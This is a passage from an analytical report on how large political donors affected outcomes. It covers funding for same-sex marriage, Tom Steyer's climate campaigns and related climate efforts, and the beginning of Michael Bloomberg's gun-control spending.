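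Republicans regained control of the chamber in the 2010 elections, so the next bill needed Republican votes. The third stream of money therefore came from Republican donors on Wall Street. Paul Singer, a hedge-fund billionaire with a gay son, recruited others, including the investor Daniel Loeb. Ken Mehlman, who had managed Bush's 2004 campaign and had recently come out as gay, lobbied Republican legislators. The New York Times reported that the donors gave more than $1 million to the lobbying effort. The new Democratic governor, Andrew Cuomo, made the bill a priority. A coalition led by Freedom to Marry coordinated the local groups and raised over $1.8 million.

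In June 2011 the bill passed by 33 votes to 29, with four Republicans in favour. Three of the nine votes gained since 2009 came from the senators who had replaced Fight Back New York's targets. Most of the others came from senators who had voted no in 2009. According to Freedom to Marry, several said they had changed their minds because so many constituents had contacted them.

Soskis thinks the spending was very likely decisive or at least played a major part. This is one of the better-supported claims, because the same chamber had rejected the policy only 18 months earlier, and public opinion can't have moved far enough in that time to explain nine votes. The credit is harder to divide between the donors and Cuomo.

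Unlike Gill, the Republican donors could assure Republican senators that they would still have friends and funders in their own party. Even so, only one of the four was still in the Senate after the 2012 elections.

### The 2012 ballot measures

By 2012, supporters of same-sex marriage had lost popular votes in more than thirty states. Their one win came in Arizona in 2006, and a second vote reversed it two years later. They then won four votes on a single day in November 2012, when Maine, Maryland and Washington approved same-sex marriage and Minnesota rejected a constitutional ban.

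The campaigns in the four states raised nearly $42 million against about $11 million for their opponents. Freedom to Marry contributed more than $5 million, Singer gave $1 million, and the Amazon founder Jeff Bezos gave $2.5 million in Washington. Much of the money came early enough for the campaigns to buy advertising at lower rates and make their case first. All four results were within about four points of 50%. In ballot-measure experiments, campaign contact has had effects of roughly that size, so the money could have decided some of these votes, though nobody can show that it did.

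The Collaborative hired an evaluator to assess what its charitable grants had achieved. The best evidence came from Maine, where donors had given about $6 million, some of it two years before the vote. Only public-education groups were working on marriage there between 2010 and early 2012, so the evaluator could compare their efforts with the polls. Support rose from 47% in November 2009 to 53% in June 2011 and stayed there until the election.

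Soskis considers this some of the strongest evidence of donor impact in the whole campaign, but Maine had no comparison group, and support was also rising nationally. In one long-running poll, national support rose from 40% to 53% between 2009 and 2011, a larger gain than Maine's. The grants may have helped produce Maine's rise or sustain it through a hostile campaign, but the polls can't separate the grants' effect from the national trend.

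In Washington, the campaign estimated that its public-education advertising, which cost a little under $1.5 million, raised support by one to three points. The measure won by more than seven points. Even a three-point gain made up entirely of former opponents would have changed the margin by only six points, so the ads probably didn't decide the result.

Maryland is a useful comparison because Freedom to Marry gave its campaign advice but no money or staff. The state hadn't met the organisation's standards for a winnable race. The campaign won anyway, with funding from the Human Rights Campaign, a large gay-rights group, and much help from politicians. The governor, Martin O'Malley, lent it pollsters, strategists and fundraisers. After Obama endorsed same-sex marriage in May, polls showed support among black voters rising by as much as ten points. Freedom to Marry had misjudged the state,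 and Obama's endorsement may have helped more there than any grant.

### The Supreme Court

The roadmap left the Supreme Court until last, but in 2009 Chad Griffin, a political consultant, set up a foundation to challenge Proposition 8 in federal court. Griffin hired Theodore Olson and David Boies, the lawyers who had opposed each other in the litigation over the 2000 presidential election. On the day Griffin announced the lawsuit, nine gay-rights groups published a letter opposing a federal challenge. Gill also criticised the plan in front of other donors. Griffin raised the first $3 million to $5 million from rich people in Hollywood instead.

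Another case began with Edie Windsor, a New York widow who faced more than $600,000 in estate taxes because the federal government didn't recognise her Canadian marriage. Gay-rights organisations told her it was the wrong time to sue. Roberta Kaplan, a partner at a large law firm, took the case for free and later brought in the ACLU.

The Supreme Court decided both cases in June 2013. It ended the Proposition 8 case on a procedural point, which let same-sex couples in California marry again but did not decide the question for other states. In Windsor's case, it struck down the central part of the Defense of Marriage Act by five votes to four. Couples used that ruling to challenge their own states' bans, and judges struck down one ban after another. On 26 June 2015, in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the same five justices ruled that every state must let same-sex couples marry.

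The groups that had opposed federal lawsuits had good reason to be cautious, even if they look too cautious in hindsight. If the court had upheld Proposition 8 in 2013, advocates might have waited many years for another chance. Both of the donors' rival strategies may have helped. Justice Anthony Kennedy, who wrote the 2013 Windsor decision and the 2015 decision, mentioned the growing number of states that had accepted same-sex marriage, and the roadmap's funders had been paying to increase that number. Kaplan thought the Proposition 8 case might have encouraged the justices to rule more broadly in Windsor's case.

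### Why the published totals differ

Wolfson put private donors' contributions to the marriage campaign at $120 million, but the Civil Marriage Collaborative counted $153 million from just 14 institutions. Both can be right only if they define the campaign differently. Wolfson's figure leaves out general support for gay-rights organisations, while the Collaborative's partners probably counted some grants that also served other purposes.

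The Haas Jr. Fund's own accounts give different totals depending on what they count. A timeline in the Stanford Social Innovation Review gives more than $60 million over 13 years for marriage and nondiscrimination work together. The fund's *Marriage Equality Timeline*, written after the 2015 ruling, gives $39 million over 14 years for the marriage campaign. The figures for Gill are even harder to reconcile. Soskis says the Gill Foundation gave more than $300 million to the marriage campaign, which exceeds the $153 million total for a group that included the foundation. The $300 million figure probably covers much of Gill's giving to gay and transgender causes in general, which Rolling Stone put at $422 million over three decades.

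Both headline totals understate the full cost of the campaign. Private foundations can do almost no lobbying, so the $153 million can't include much ballot-measure money. The losing campaign against Proposition 8 and the four winning campaigns of 2012 together raised about $86 million. Adding that to the $153 million gives roughly $240 million, not counting Gill's political spending, the New York campaign or most of the legal costs. For a donor estimating the cost of a similar campaign, that figure is a better starting point than $120 million.

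### How much the donors changed

Soskis concludes that the campaign probably couldn't have won so much so quickly without philanthropic funding, but leaves open whether it would have won eventually. Karnofsky (2018), in *History of Philanthropy Case Study*, writes on behalf of Open Philanthropy that donors probably played a role, but so did broad cultural trends, such as more people being openly gay and more people knowing someone who was.

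A sceptic could go further and argue, with good reason, that public opinion was moving anyway and that the courts then legalised same-sex marriage. Support for same-sex marriage rose from 27% to 35% between 1996 and 1999, before Freedom to Marry existed. Gill has said that the most important force by far was people coming out to their friends and families. When the Supreme Court ruled in 2015, 37 states already allowed same-sex marriage: 26 through court rulings, eight through legislation and three by popular vote. Private lawyers began the suits in three of the four states whose cases the Supreme Court heard. Kennedy had also written the 2003 decision that struck down laws against gay sex, before most of the campaign's money was spent.

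But rising support doesn't change the law by itself. The historian Nathaniel Frank, whose book Soskis relied on heavily, points out that gun control had about as much public support as same-sex marriage and made far less progress. Courts could rule only on cases brought to them, and organisations that donors had supported for years did much of the legal work. Ric Weiland, an early Microsoft employee, left a foundation nearly $68 million, mainly for such groups. Court rulings could also be undone, as Hawaii's was. Massachusetts kept its ruling because an organised, funded campaign stopped the amendment that would have overturned it.

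The evidence that advocacy itself moved opinion is weaker. Researchers at the Williams Institute at the University of California, Los Angeles, found that support grew fastest in states that legalised same-sex marriage. Legalisation may have made people more accepting, but states where attitudes were already changing quickly were also more likely to legalise. According to the campaigns' polls, at least half of the national shift came from people changing their minds rather than from younger generations replacing older ones, but having a gay relative could have changed their minds as easily as seeing an ad.

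Most plausibly, donors brought the national victory forward, though nobody has estimated by how many years. The timing may have been important because *Obergefell* was decided by one vote. Justice Kennedy, who was in the majority, retired in 2018, and by the end of 2020 conservatives held six of the nine seats. If the campaign had taken five years longer, it would have faced a court much less likely to agree, even with a larger majority of the public behind it.

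### Whether the victory has lasted

The same change in the court is now the main threat to the ruling. When the justices ended the federal right to abortion in 2022, Clarence Thomas suggested that they should reconsider same-sex marriage too. Congress responded with the Respect for Marriage Act, which passed with votes from 39 Republicans in the House and 12 in the Senate. The act requires states to recognise marriages from other states, but not to issue licences to same-sex couples.

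In 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal from Kim Davis, a former Kentucky clerk who had refused to issue marriage licences to same-sex couples and wanted the court to overturn *Obergefell*. The ruling remains in place, but declining a case sets no precedent, so the justices can still hear another challenge.

Public support for same-sex marriage fell from a peak of 71% in 2022 and 2023 to 65% in May 2026, according to Gallup. Most of the fall was among Republicans, whose support dropped from 55% in 2022 to 37%. That is still well above the 22% of 2004, as a chart of Gallup's figures in *Republican support for marriage equality, LGBTQ+ rights sinks* (Lotz, 2026) shows. But Democratic support has risen from 54% to 87% since 2004, so the gap between the parties has widened from 32 points to 50. Singer and Mehlman would have a harder job today. PRRI, a research group that polls on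 religion and politics, found in *Support for LGBTQ Rights in 2026* (2026) that support for laws against discrimination has also fallen, from 80% in 2022 to 68%.

State votes have gone the other way. Nevada replaced its constitutional ban in 2020, and California, Colorado and Hawaii repealed theirs in 2024. In November 2026 Virginia voted to replace its ban with a guarantee that two adults may marry regardless of sex, gender or race. The amendment won 57% of the vote, about the same share that had approved the ban in 2006. *Voter turnout for Virginia constitutional amendments transcended partisanship* (Woods, 2026) presents this as part of a cross-party result. The evidence of cross-party support is better for the abortion-rights amendment on the same ballot, which won over 62% and did slightly better than the state's Democratic senator. The marriage amendment won about five points less than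 that in a very good year for Democrats.

When Virginia's amendment takes effect on 1 January 2027, 26 other states will still have unenforceable limits on same-sex marriage in their constitutions (McFall, 2026, *State constitutions with same-sex marriage restrictions after Virginia vote*). If the Supreme Court overturned its 2015 ruling, many of those limits could come back into force, and couples there would have to marry in another state and rely on the 2022 law for recognition at home. Removing the limits would take a statewide vote in each state. Freedom to Marry and the Civil Marriage Collaborative cannot fund campaigns for those votes because both closed soon after the 2015 ruling, as their funders had planned.

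## Tom Steyer and climate change in elections

Tom Steyer founded the San Francisco hedge fund Farallon Capital in 1986 and left it in 2012. He has since spent hundreds of millions of dollars on politics, and climate change is his best-known cause. He began with two California ballot campaigns and won both by more than 20 points, but he did much worse when he turned to electing candidates. Other climate donors funded lobbying of Congress or efforts to close coal plants, and comparing their results with his helps show how much of his trouble came from the issue and how much from his methods.

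### Defending California's climate law

In 2006 California passed AB 32, which required the state to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 1990 levels by 2020. Proposition 23, on the ballot in November 2010, would have suspended the law until unemployment fell to 5.5% and stayed there for a year. Unemployment was above 12%, and the state had met that condition only three times in three decades, according to CBS News' *$46M Spent On Failed Calif. Global Warming Measure*. The proposition's main funders were the Texas refiners Valero and Tesoro.

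The best account of the campaign against Proposition 23 comes from people who ran it. *Defeating California's Dirty Energy Initiative* (2010), by E2, a business group that supports environmental laws, describes an April poll of 1,200 likely voters. The measure had a good chance of passing if voters saw it as a way to protect jobs, but they turned against it when they heard that it would make the air dirtier or that Texas oil companies were paying for it. The campaign therefore talked mainly about dirty air and Texas oil, and avoided defending the details of AB 32.

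Steyer committed $5 million early and co-chaired the campaign with George Shultz, Ronald Reagan's former secretary of state. Arnold Schwarzenegger, the Republican governor who had signed AB 32, recruited Shultz and persuaded most large Californian companies not to take sides. The oil industry was divided. Independent refiners wanted to avoid the cost of complying with the law, but BP, Exxon and Chevron had other sources of income and stayed neutral, and Shell opposed the measure. Meg Whitman, the Republican candidate for governor, also opposed it.

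Proposition 23 lost by 61.6% to 38.4%. Its opponents spent more than $36 million and its supporters spent $10.5 million. Ballotpedia's *Donations to California's 2010 ballot propositions* lists $6.1 million from Steyer and his wife, Kat Taylor, to the campaigns on this measure and one other. The Los Angeles Times' *Prop. 23 battle marks new era in environmental politics* (2010) also attributes the defeat to the work of 3,200 volunteers and 2.8 million phone calls.

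The measure fell nearly 12 points short of passing, and the average effect in ballot-measure experiments is about 3 points, so advertising and phone calls probably don't explain a margin that large. The opposing coalition may have mattered more by depriving the measure's supporters of money. The sponsor had predicted a $50 million budget, but by mid-October the supporters had raised only about $9 million and had stopped advertising.

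Opponents of Proposition 23 also had the easier job of defending an existing law. Legal Planet's *Prop 23 and what it says or doesnt about Californians view* (2010) called it disingenuous to claim that the measure would roll back air pollution laws, and questioned whether the vote was a clear verdict on climate policy. On the same day, Californians passed Proposition 26, which made it harder for the state to charge environmental fees. Chevron, which was neutral on Proposition 23, helped fund the campaign for Proposition 26.

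The victory has lasted. California met its 2020 target four years early, and in 2025 the legislature extended the state's carbon market to 2045.

### Proposition 39 and the companies that backed down

Steyer designed the next measure, Proposition 39, himself. It was on the ballot in 2012 and imposed a single tax formula on companies that operated in several states. A 2009 budget deal had let these companies choose between two formulas, which allowed some out-of-state firms to pay less tax than Californian ones. Kevin de León, a Democratic state senator, had tried for three years to end the choice, but the companies' lobbyists had blocked every attempt. Supporters expected the measure to raise $1 billion a year, half of which would go to clean energy projects for the first five years.

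Steyer provided $29.5 million of the Proposition 39 campaign's $31.4 million, according to ABC7 News. *The hardball tactics that got Prop. 39 tax hike passed* (Reed, 2012), a hostile commentary, quotes a Ventura County Star column on how the campaign kept its most likely opponents out. The campaign bought full-page newspaper ads with photographs of four companies' chief executives and asked them not to oppose the measure. Two of the companies, General Motors and Kimberly-Clark, held out until late September, when the campaign threatened them with television ads. Within two days, all four had promised not to fight the measure. Steyer had already deposited $21 million, so the companies knew he could carry out the threat.

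The story comes largely from De León and the campaign's consultant, Chris Lehane, who had good reason to tell it favourably. But companies that had beaten the same proposal for three years contributed only $45,000 to oppose it this time. *Voters pass Proposition 39 on corporate taxes, AP says* (Halper, 2012) reports that they chose not to fight even though they faced tax increases of millions of dollars. The measure passed with 61% of the vote. This is better evidence of deterrence than Fairshake's campaign against Katie Porter, because the companies' behaviour changed within days of a specific threat.

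CBS News' *California Tax Measure To Create Green Jobs Falling Far Short Of Expectations* (2015) reported that the law had created 1,700 jobs in three years, compared with the more than 11,000 a year that had been promised. Supporters had told voters that the clean energy fund would get up to $550 million a year, but it got between $279 million and $381 million. More than half of the $297 million that schools had received went to consultants and energy auditors, and the oversight board had never met.

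The California Citizens Oversight Board's *Proposition 39 Clean Energy Jobs Act Report to the Legislature* (2022) estimates 19,812 jobs, but that includes jobs at suppliers and jobs supported by workers' spending, so it isn't comparable with the earlier figure of 1,700. Completed projects at schools and community colleges were cutting greenhouse gas emissions by about 200,000 tons a year, roughly 0.05% of California's total. Steyer had won a permanent tax change, but the guaranteed clean energy money ended in 2018.

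### The 2014 midterms

Steyer set up NextGen Climate in 2013 as a 501(c)(4) with an allied super PAC. FactCheck.org's *NextGen Climate Action* (2014) puts his spending on the 2013 race for governor of Virginia at $8 million. NextGen's ads attacked the Republican candidate, Ken Cuccinelli, for using his powers as attorney general to investigate a climate scientist. Cuccinelli lost. In a Washington State Senate race, Steyer's money helped pay for ads accusing the Republican candidate of voting to cut cancer screening, but she won. The ads' subject suggests that their makers didn't expect climate change to win many votes there.

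NextGen planned a more ambitious campaign for 2014. Lehane, by then Steyer's chief strategist, told reporters in May that the group would make climate change a wedge issue, one that divides the other party's supporters or makes its position a political liability. MPR News' *Billionaire environmentalist targets 7 elections* (2014) reports that Lehane compared the cause to marriage equality, civil rights and women's suffrage, and said that change came once campaigners had defined those issues as matters of right and wrong. NextGen would present seven Republicans as science deniers, tie them to fossil fuel donors and talk about local harms such as flood insurance costs in Florida and asthma in Colorado. Its ads and canvassing would mostly target Democrats who might not vote.

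The comparison with same-sex marriage left out that campaign's move to gentler messages and its reliance on Republican allies in New York. Lehane planned to attack a "Republican troglodyte brand". That might get loyal Democrats to vote, but it gave Republican politicians no reason to take up climate change.

All seven candidates whom NextGen supported were Democrats, and three won.

| Race | NextGen's candidate | Republican opponent | Result for NextGen |
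|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, Senate | Gary Peters | Terri Lynn Land | Won by 13 points |
| Pennsylvania, governor | Tom Wolf | Tom Corbett | Won by 10 points |
| New Hampshire, Senate | Jeanne Shaheen | Scott Brown | Won by 3 points |
| Florida, governor | Charlie Crist | Rick Scott | Lost by 1 point |
| Colorado, Senate | Mark Udall | Cory Gardner | Lost by 2 points |
| Maine, governor | Mike Michaud | Paul LePage | Lost by 5 points |
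| Iowa, Senate | Bruce Braley | Joni Ernst | Lost by 8 points |

Sides and colleagues estimate that even an extreme swing in television advertising changes a Senate margin by only about 2 points, so Steyer's money probably didn't decide any of the three wins. The losses are weak evidence that his spending failed, because 2014 was a wave election for Republicans, though Florida and Colorado were close enough that a better campaign might have won them.

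### Why the spending totals differ

Reports of Steyer's 2014 spending range from $67 million to more than $74 million because they count different contributions. The New Republic's *Tom Steyer* (2014) uses the lower figure, which matches the $66.9 million he had personally given to NextGen's super PAC by 25 October. His and Taylor's other disclosed gifts brought the total to nearly $74 million by that date. Later filings raised it slightly, and the Los Angeles Times' *Tom Steyer was biggest of mega-donors, analysis shows* (2014) gives more than $74 million.

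These totals exclude any undisclosed gifts from Steyer to NextGen's 501(c)(4) and don't show how much money went to the seven races. The super PAC reported spending $57 million by late October, including $5.5 million for a committee that supported Democratic Senate candidates in general. NextGen had aimed for $100 million and hoped other donors would provide about half. Few did, so the group had a narrow base of support among donors as well as politicians.

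### How little voters cared, and Steyer's defence

In late September 2014, Gallup asked voters how important each of 13 issues was to their vote for Congress. Climate change ranked near the bottom for both parties, according to Gallup's *Economy, Government Top Election Issues for Both Parties*. Gallup (2014) separately reported that voters trusted Democrats more to deal with climate change, by a double-digit margin, but the issue's low importance to voters limited how much that trust could help Democrats.

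The broader subject of the environment mattered to more voters. Pew Research Center's *Wide Partisan Differences Over the Issues That Matter in 2014* (2014) found that about seven in ten Democratic voters called it very important to their vote, but no more than about four in ten Republicans did. Among voters under 30, 64% did. NextGen could therefore reasonably hope to use the issue to bring young Democrats to the polls, but it had much less chance of dividing Republicans.

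Steyer said he didn't regret the spending. In HuffPost's *Tom Steyer Claims Success In Very Expensive Effort* (2014), he argued that NextGen had built voter contacts and volunteers for a strategy that was always meant to run until 2016, and had forced candidates to talk about climate change. Gardner had run ads about his support for wind power, Scott had agreed to meet climate scientists, and several Republicans had stopped denying climate change and begun saying they weren't scientists.

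These changes were real, but they hardly affected how the winners voted. In January 2015 the Senate voted on a statement that human activity contributes significantly to climate change. Gardner and Ernst were not among the five Republicans who supported it. Steyer's argument about voter contacts was stronger, because NextGen could use those contacts again two years later.

### The youth vote in 2016

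Steyer was again the largest individual donor to federal campaigns in 2016, giving $87.6 million. The Washington Times (2017) counted four wins in the eight races where NextGen endorsed a candidate. Hillary Clinton lost the presidency and three of the six Senate candidates lost, while Roy Cooper narrowly won the governorship of North Carolina. NextGen did not base its endorsements on party alone. It refused to endorse Michael Bennet, a Democratic senator from Colorado who won anyway, because he had supported the Keystone XL oil pipeline.

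NextGen put most of its effort into young voters. The day before the election, NextGen Climate's *How Climate & Clean Energy Are Winning The 2016 Election Cycle* (2016) reported $55 million in spending, 296,247 new voter registrations and 9 million pieces of mail, and suggested that climate change could win Clinton the presidency. These figures measure NextGen's activity rather than what the spending changed.

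National turnout among people aged 18 to 29 rose only from 49% in 2012 to 50% in 2016, according to researchers at Tufts University. Steyer said it had risen by 20% where NextGen concentrated its work. NextGen Climate's *Looking Back at NGCs 2016 Millennial Vote Program* (2017) uses different data and puts youth turnout at 46% nationally and close to 55% in battleground states. But turnout is usually higher in battleground states, where both parties campaign hardest, and NextGen chose where to work. A comparison with a random sample of campuses left without organisers would have been far more informative.

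The oil and gas consultant Simon Lomax told The Washington Times that Steyer's message had driven blue-collar voters away from the Democrats. Union voters did move towards Donald Trump, but there are many possible reasons for that, and nobody has shown that NextGen's ads were one of them. Steyer said, as he had after 2014, that he wouldn't have done anything differently.

Steyer kept funding the youth programme. Hargreaves (2018), in *NextGen America’s Efforts in the 2018 Midterm Elections*, reports that NextGen spent $33 million and registered 257,857 voters that year. Youth turnout rose sharply in 2018, but the rise was nationwide and included states where NextGen wasn't working.

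### Arizona's Proposition 127

In 2018 Steyer also returned to ballot measures. NextGen provided nearly all of the roughly $23 million behind Arizona's Proposition 127, which would have amended the state constitution to require regulated utilities to get 50% of their electricity from renewable sources by 2030. The existing requirement was 15% by 2025.

This time the opponent didn't back down, and Pinnacle West, the parent company of Arizona's largest utility, spent about $38 million. Its campaign warned that bills would rise and that the state's nuclear plant might have to close. It also told Arizonans that a California billionaire was trying to write their constitution, much as Steyer's side had warned Californians about Texas oil companies in 2010. The Republican attorney general's office added to the ballot description that the requirement would apply "irrespective of cost to consumers".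 The measure lost by more than two to one.

Results in two other states the same year suggest that the utility's opposition had a large effect on the outcome. In Nevada, NextGen also supported a measure with almost the same target. The state's main utility stayed neutral, and 59% of voters approved the measure. In Michigan, a group backed by NextGen began collecting signatures for a measure, then dropped it after two large utilities agreed to a clean energy goal for 2030, half of which would come from energy savings.

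Steyer's threat worked when fighting him would have cost a company more than giving in. The California tax rule affected only a small part of General Motors' national business, but Pinnacle West earned nearly all its income in Arizona, so the measure there affected its whole future. An initiative's sponsor can estimate the likely opposition by working out how much the measure would cost the company best able to fight it.

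### The campaign for a federal cap-and-trade law

The largest attempt to pass a federal climate law, a cap-and-trade bill, had failed before Steyer founded NextGen. Under cap and trade, the government limits total emissions and issues permits that companies can buy and sell. In 2007 several environmental groups joined large companies, including General Electric and Duke Energy, in the US Climate Action Partnership, which wrote a detailed proposal. The House passed a bill based partly on it in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212, with eight Republicans in favour and 44 Democrats against. The Senate never voted on the bill, and Democratic leaders gave up in July 2010.

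Foundations paid for much of the advocacy. Matthew Nisbet, a communication researcher, counted at least $368 million in climate and energy grants from nine foundations between 2008 and 2010, though much of that money went to work other than advocacy. In *Climate Shift* (2011), he argued that environmental groups and their allies had roughly matched their opponents' resources. Critics replied that his comparison included the lobbying budgets of companies such as General Electric, which lobbied on many subjects. In 2009, oil and gas companies spent about $175 million on federal lobbying, and environmental groups spent about $22 million.

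In *Naming the Problem* (2013), the best-known diagnosis of the failure, the political scientist Theda Skocpol argued that environmental leaders had relied on a bargain among insiders and expected their corporate partners to bring Republican votes. But Republican voters had been turning against climate action since about 2007, and Republican politicians feared losing a primary more than disappointing executives. Bob Inglis, a South Carolina congressman who had proposed a carbon tax, lost a primary runoff in 2010 by more than 40 points, though he had also angered party voters on other issues.

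Skocpol compared this with the campaign for Barack Obama's health care law. Health reformers had built a coalition with organisers in most states, who could pressure wavering Democrats. Climate advocates had few organised supporters outside Washington, and their ads talked about green jobs without explaining the policy. Skocpol recommended years of local organising and a simpler bill that would sell the permits and return the money to the public in equal payments.

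Joseph Romm, who wrote the blog *Climate Progress*, put more of the blame on Obama, who took up health care first and did little to push the climate bill. Eric Pooley, whose book *The Climate War* (2010) follows the negotiations, also faulted the White House. The recession made any rise in energy prices harder to defend, and the bill needed 60 Senate votes. Democrats from coal states had local reasons to oppose it that didn't apply to health care, and better organising might not have changed their votes.

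Later research gives some support to both sides. Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode estimated in 2019 that lobbying by companies had lowered the bill's chance of becoming law from 55% to 42%. If that is right, the bill had a real chance of passing, and organised opposition significantly reduced it. But Skocpol's proposed payments now look less promising. Canada returned most of the revenue from its carbon tax to households, and Matto Mildenberger and colleagues found in 2022 that the payments had done little to increase support for the tax. Canada ended the consumer tax in 2025.

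Skocpol was right that corporate endorsements couldn't deliver Republican votes, but it is much less clear that local organising could have produced 60 votes by 2010. The marriage campaign had avoided that problem by winning in states before seeking a national victory.

### Beyond Coal

Beyond Coal, a Sierra Club campaign to close coal-fired power plants, needed no votes in Congress. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, gave it $50 million in 2011 and more than $90 million in two further grants by 2017. Its lawyers and organisers worked in the states, where they challenged pollution permits and took part in hearings before utility regulators. They often argued that a coal plant cost customers more than the alternatives, which made sense even to regulators who had no interest in climate change. Charitable money could pay for nearly all of this work because tax law doesn't treat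 arguments before a court or regulator as lobbying.

Coal's share of American electricity fell from about 45% in 2010 to about 15% in 2024. By 2023, the campaign counted more than 370 of about 530 coal plants as closed or scheduled to close.

The credit it deserves is hard to measure because natural gas became so cheap. The average price fell from nearly $9 per million British thermal units in 2008 to under $3 in 2012 as shale drilling spread. The Department of Energy said in a 2017 report that cheap gas was the biggest cause of coal plant closures. Trevor Houser and colleagues at Columbia University attributed 49% of the fall in coal use between 2011 and 2016 to competition from gas, 26% to weaker demand than expected and 18% to renewable energy.

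Those percentages don't settle the question, because the Columbia study measured how much coal the country burned, and a plant can run less without closing. Many utilities are local monopolies that pass fuel costs on to customers and earn a regulated return on the money invested in their plants. They may therefore have little reason to close an expensive plant, so someone has to make the case for closure to the regulator. On this view, cheap gas made the closures affordable, and the campaign got utilities to act on the prices sooner.

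The campaign also chose its targets and probably favoured old plants that were already struggling, so simply comparing those plants with others would give it too much credit.

The campaign could have been good value even if gas caused most of the closures and the campaign's own effect was small. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Bloomberg's roughly $140 million brought forward the closure of 50 plants by one year, that each plant emitted 2 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, and that gas plants with half the emissions replaced them. The money would have prevented 50 million tons of emissions at about $3 a ton.

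A closed plant is also harder to bring back than a repealed law, because owners usually dismantle it. Planned closures are less certain. In 2025 the Trump administration began using emergency powers to keep some plants open past their closing dates, starting with the J.H. Campbell plant in Michigan.

### The Inflation Reduction Act and the 2025 cuts

Congress finally passed a major climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act, in August 2022. It provided about $370 billion for energy and climate over ten years, mostly through tax credits for clean power, electric cars and factories. It set no limit on emissions and imposed few visible costs on voters. Democrats passed it without any Republican votes in either chamber, using a budget procedure that needed only a simple majority in the Senate, where the vice president broke a 50–50 tie.

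This vote is the best defence of Steyer's election spending. Five senators whom NextGen had supported in 2014 and 2016 voted for the law: Shaheen, Peters, Tammy Duckworth, Catherine Cortez Masto and Maggie Hassan. It would have failed if any one of them had voted against it. Hassan had beaten the Republican Kelly Ayotte in New Hampshire in 2016 by 1,017 votes. A group that persuaded just over 500 people to switch sides, or got 1,018 more Hassan supporters to vote, would have decided the seat. Many groups worked on that race, and several could have been decisive at once, but a win rate of four in eight does not reflect this possibility.

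The same race shows a drawback of working through one party. Ayotte and Mark Kirk, the Illinois senator whom Duckworth defeated, were two of the five Republicans who had voted in 2015 for the statement on human activity and climate change. Ayotte had also supported Obama's limits on power plant emissions. Replacing them with Democrats added Senate votes for climate legislation in 2022 but left fewer Republicans willing to defend climate policy within their own party.

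Republicans took control of Washington in 2025, and in July Congress ended the tax credits for electric cars and home improvements and gave wind and solar developers a short deadline to start construction or finish their projects. Credits for nuclear power, batteries and carbon capture mostly survived. The Senate vote was again 51 to 50, with a Republican vice president breaking the tie.

Much of the new investment had gone to Republican districts, and some of the law's supporters had hoped this would protect it. In March, 21 House Republicans signed a letter in favour of keeping energy tax credits. Local economic benefits gave them a reason to ask for changes, but nearly all of them voted for the final version of their party's main bill.

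### Steyer's own campaigns

Steyer has also paid for his own campaigns. He spent $342 million running for president in 2020 and won no delegates. In November 2025 he entered the race for governor of California, where he spent $216 million of his own money, according to the Miami Herald's *Ad nauseam* (2026). Together, the two campaigns cost more than three times as much as his reported federal donations in 2014 and 2016 combined.

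California puts all candidates for governor in one primary, and the top two advance regardless of party. Steyer finished third with 22.9%, behind the Democrat Xavier Becerra with 28.1% and the Republican Steve Hilton with 24.7%, according to the certified results in the Santa Monica Daily Press's *Election Results* (2026). Steyer spent about $102 for each vote he received.

Steyer had started at 1% in the polls, so the advertising probably made him a serious candidate. A media buyer who had worked on his presidential campaign thought he stopped gaining because voters felt he was trying to buy their support. Steyer's message also had an obvious problem. He ran on taxing billionaires and reducing the influence of money in politics, and rivals pointed out that some of his fortune came from fossil fuels. In a May poll, Becerra led him slightly even among strongly liberal voters.

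Climate change was only part of Steyer's campaign. *In California, a Former Biden Official Will Face Fox News Personality* (Washington, 2026) describes a platform about redistributing wealth, and Steyer also promised single-payer health care. But he also promised to break up power companies, and Chevron and the utility PG&E put millions of dollars into committees that opposed him. *Steyer’s exit from California governor’s race could spell bad news* (Nieves, 2026) reports that environmental advocates expected climate change to fade from the race after he lost. Steyer endorsed Becerra, whom his ads had attacked for taking oil industry money, and *It’s official* (Kuang, 2026) reports that Becerra won the governorship in November.

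## Michael Bloomberg and gun safety

Michael Bloomberg, the media billionaire who was mayor of New York City until the end of 2013, has probably given more money to gun control than anyone else in America. A spokesman put the total at $270 million between 2007 and 2020. Bloomberg first tried to defeat politicians who opposed gun laws, with some early success. After two public defeats in 2013, he kept spending on candidates but put much more into a membership organisation and state campaigns.

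### A super PAC against pro-gun Democrats

Bloomberg and Boston's mayor, Thomas Menino, founded Mayors Against Illegal Guns in 2006. In October 2012 Bloomberg set up a super PAC and spent nearly $10 million through it in the few weeks before the election. FactCheck.org's *Independence USA* says that the PAC also chose candidates for their views on education and same-sex marriage, so gun control doesn't account for all of that money.

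The largest sum, $3.3 million, went into a House race in southern California, where the state's primary system had put two Democrats on the November ballot. The incumbent, Joe Baca, had won endorsements from the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights lobby. The PAC spent nearly three times as much as both candidates combined, and it chose the race partly because neither could afford television advertising, according to WGBH's *How to Oust a Congressman SuperPAC Style* (2012). Baca's challenger, Gloria Negrete McLeod, won with 56% of the vote. A local columnist said Bloomberg was probably the only person involved who cared about gun control.

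In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at a school in Newtown, Connecticut. Two months later, Bloomberg's PAC spent $2.2 million on a Democratic primary for a safe House seat in the Chicago area. That was four times what the five leading candidates had spent combined, according to Northern Public Radio's *Bloomberg's Anti-NRA Message — And Money — Could Sway House Race In Chicago* (2013). Most of the PAC's money paid for attacks on Debbie Halvorson, a former congresswoman with a top rating from the NRA. Robin Kelly, the candidate Bloomberg supported, beat Halvorson 52% to 25%.

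Both races suited a big spender because they lacked party labels and well-funded rivals. The ads may have been only partly responsible for Kelly's win in Illinois. Halvorson had led early polls because nearly two dozen candidates were dividing the rest of the vote, and two of Kelly's main rivals dropped out before election day. In Florida, the PAC spent $2.3 million against a Republican incumbent, who won.

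Both victories were in seats that Democrats would have held anyway. Republicans controlled the House until 2019, so two more votes for gun control weren't enough to pass a bill. The spending made more sense as a warning to other Democrats.

### The Senate vote of April 2013

After the Newtown shooting, Senators Joe Manchin, a Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Republican, proposed requiring background checks for gun sales at gun shows and online. Federal law required checks only when the seller was a licensed dealer. The Senate voted 54 to 46 in favor, but the proposal needed 60 votes to pass. Four Republicans supported it, and four Democrats from conservative states opposed it: Mark Pryor, Mark Begich, Max Baucus and Heidi Heitkamp. The Democratic leader, Harry Reid, supported the proposal but voted no so that he could call another vote later.

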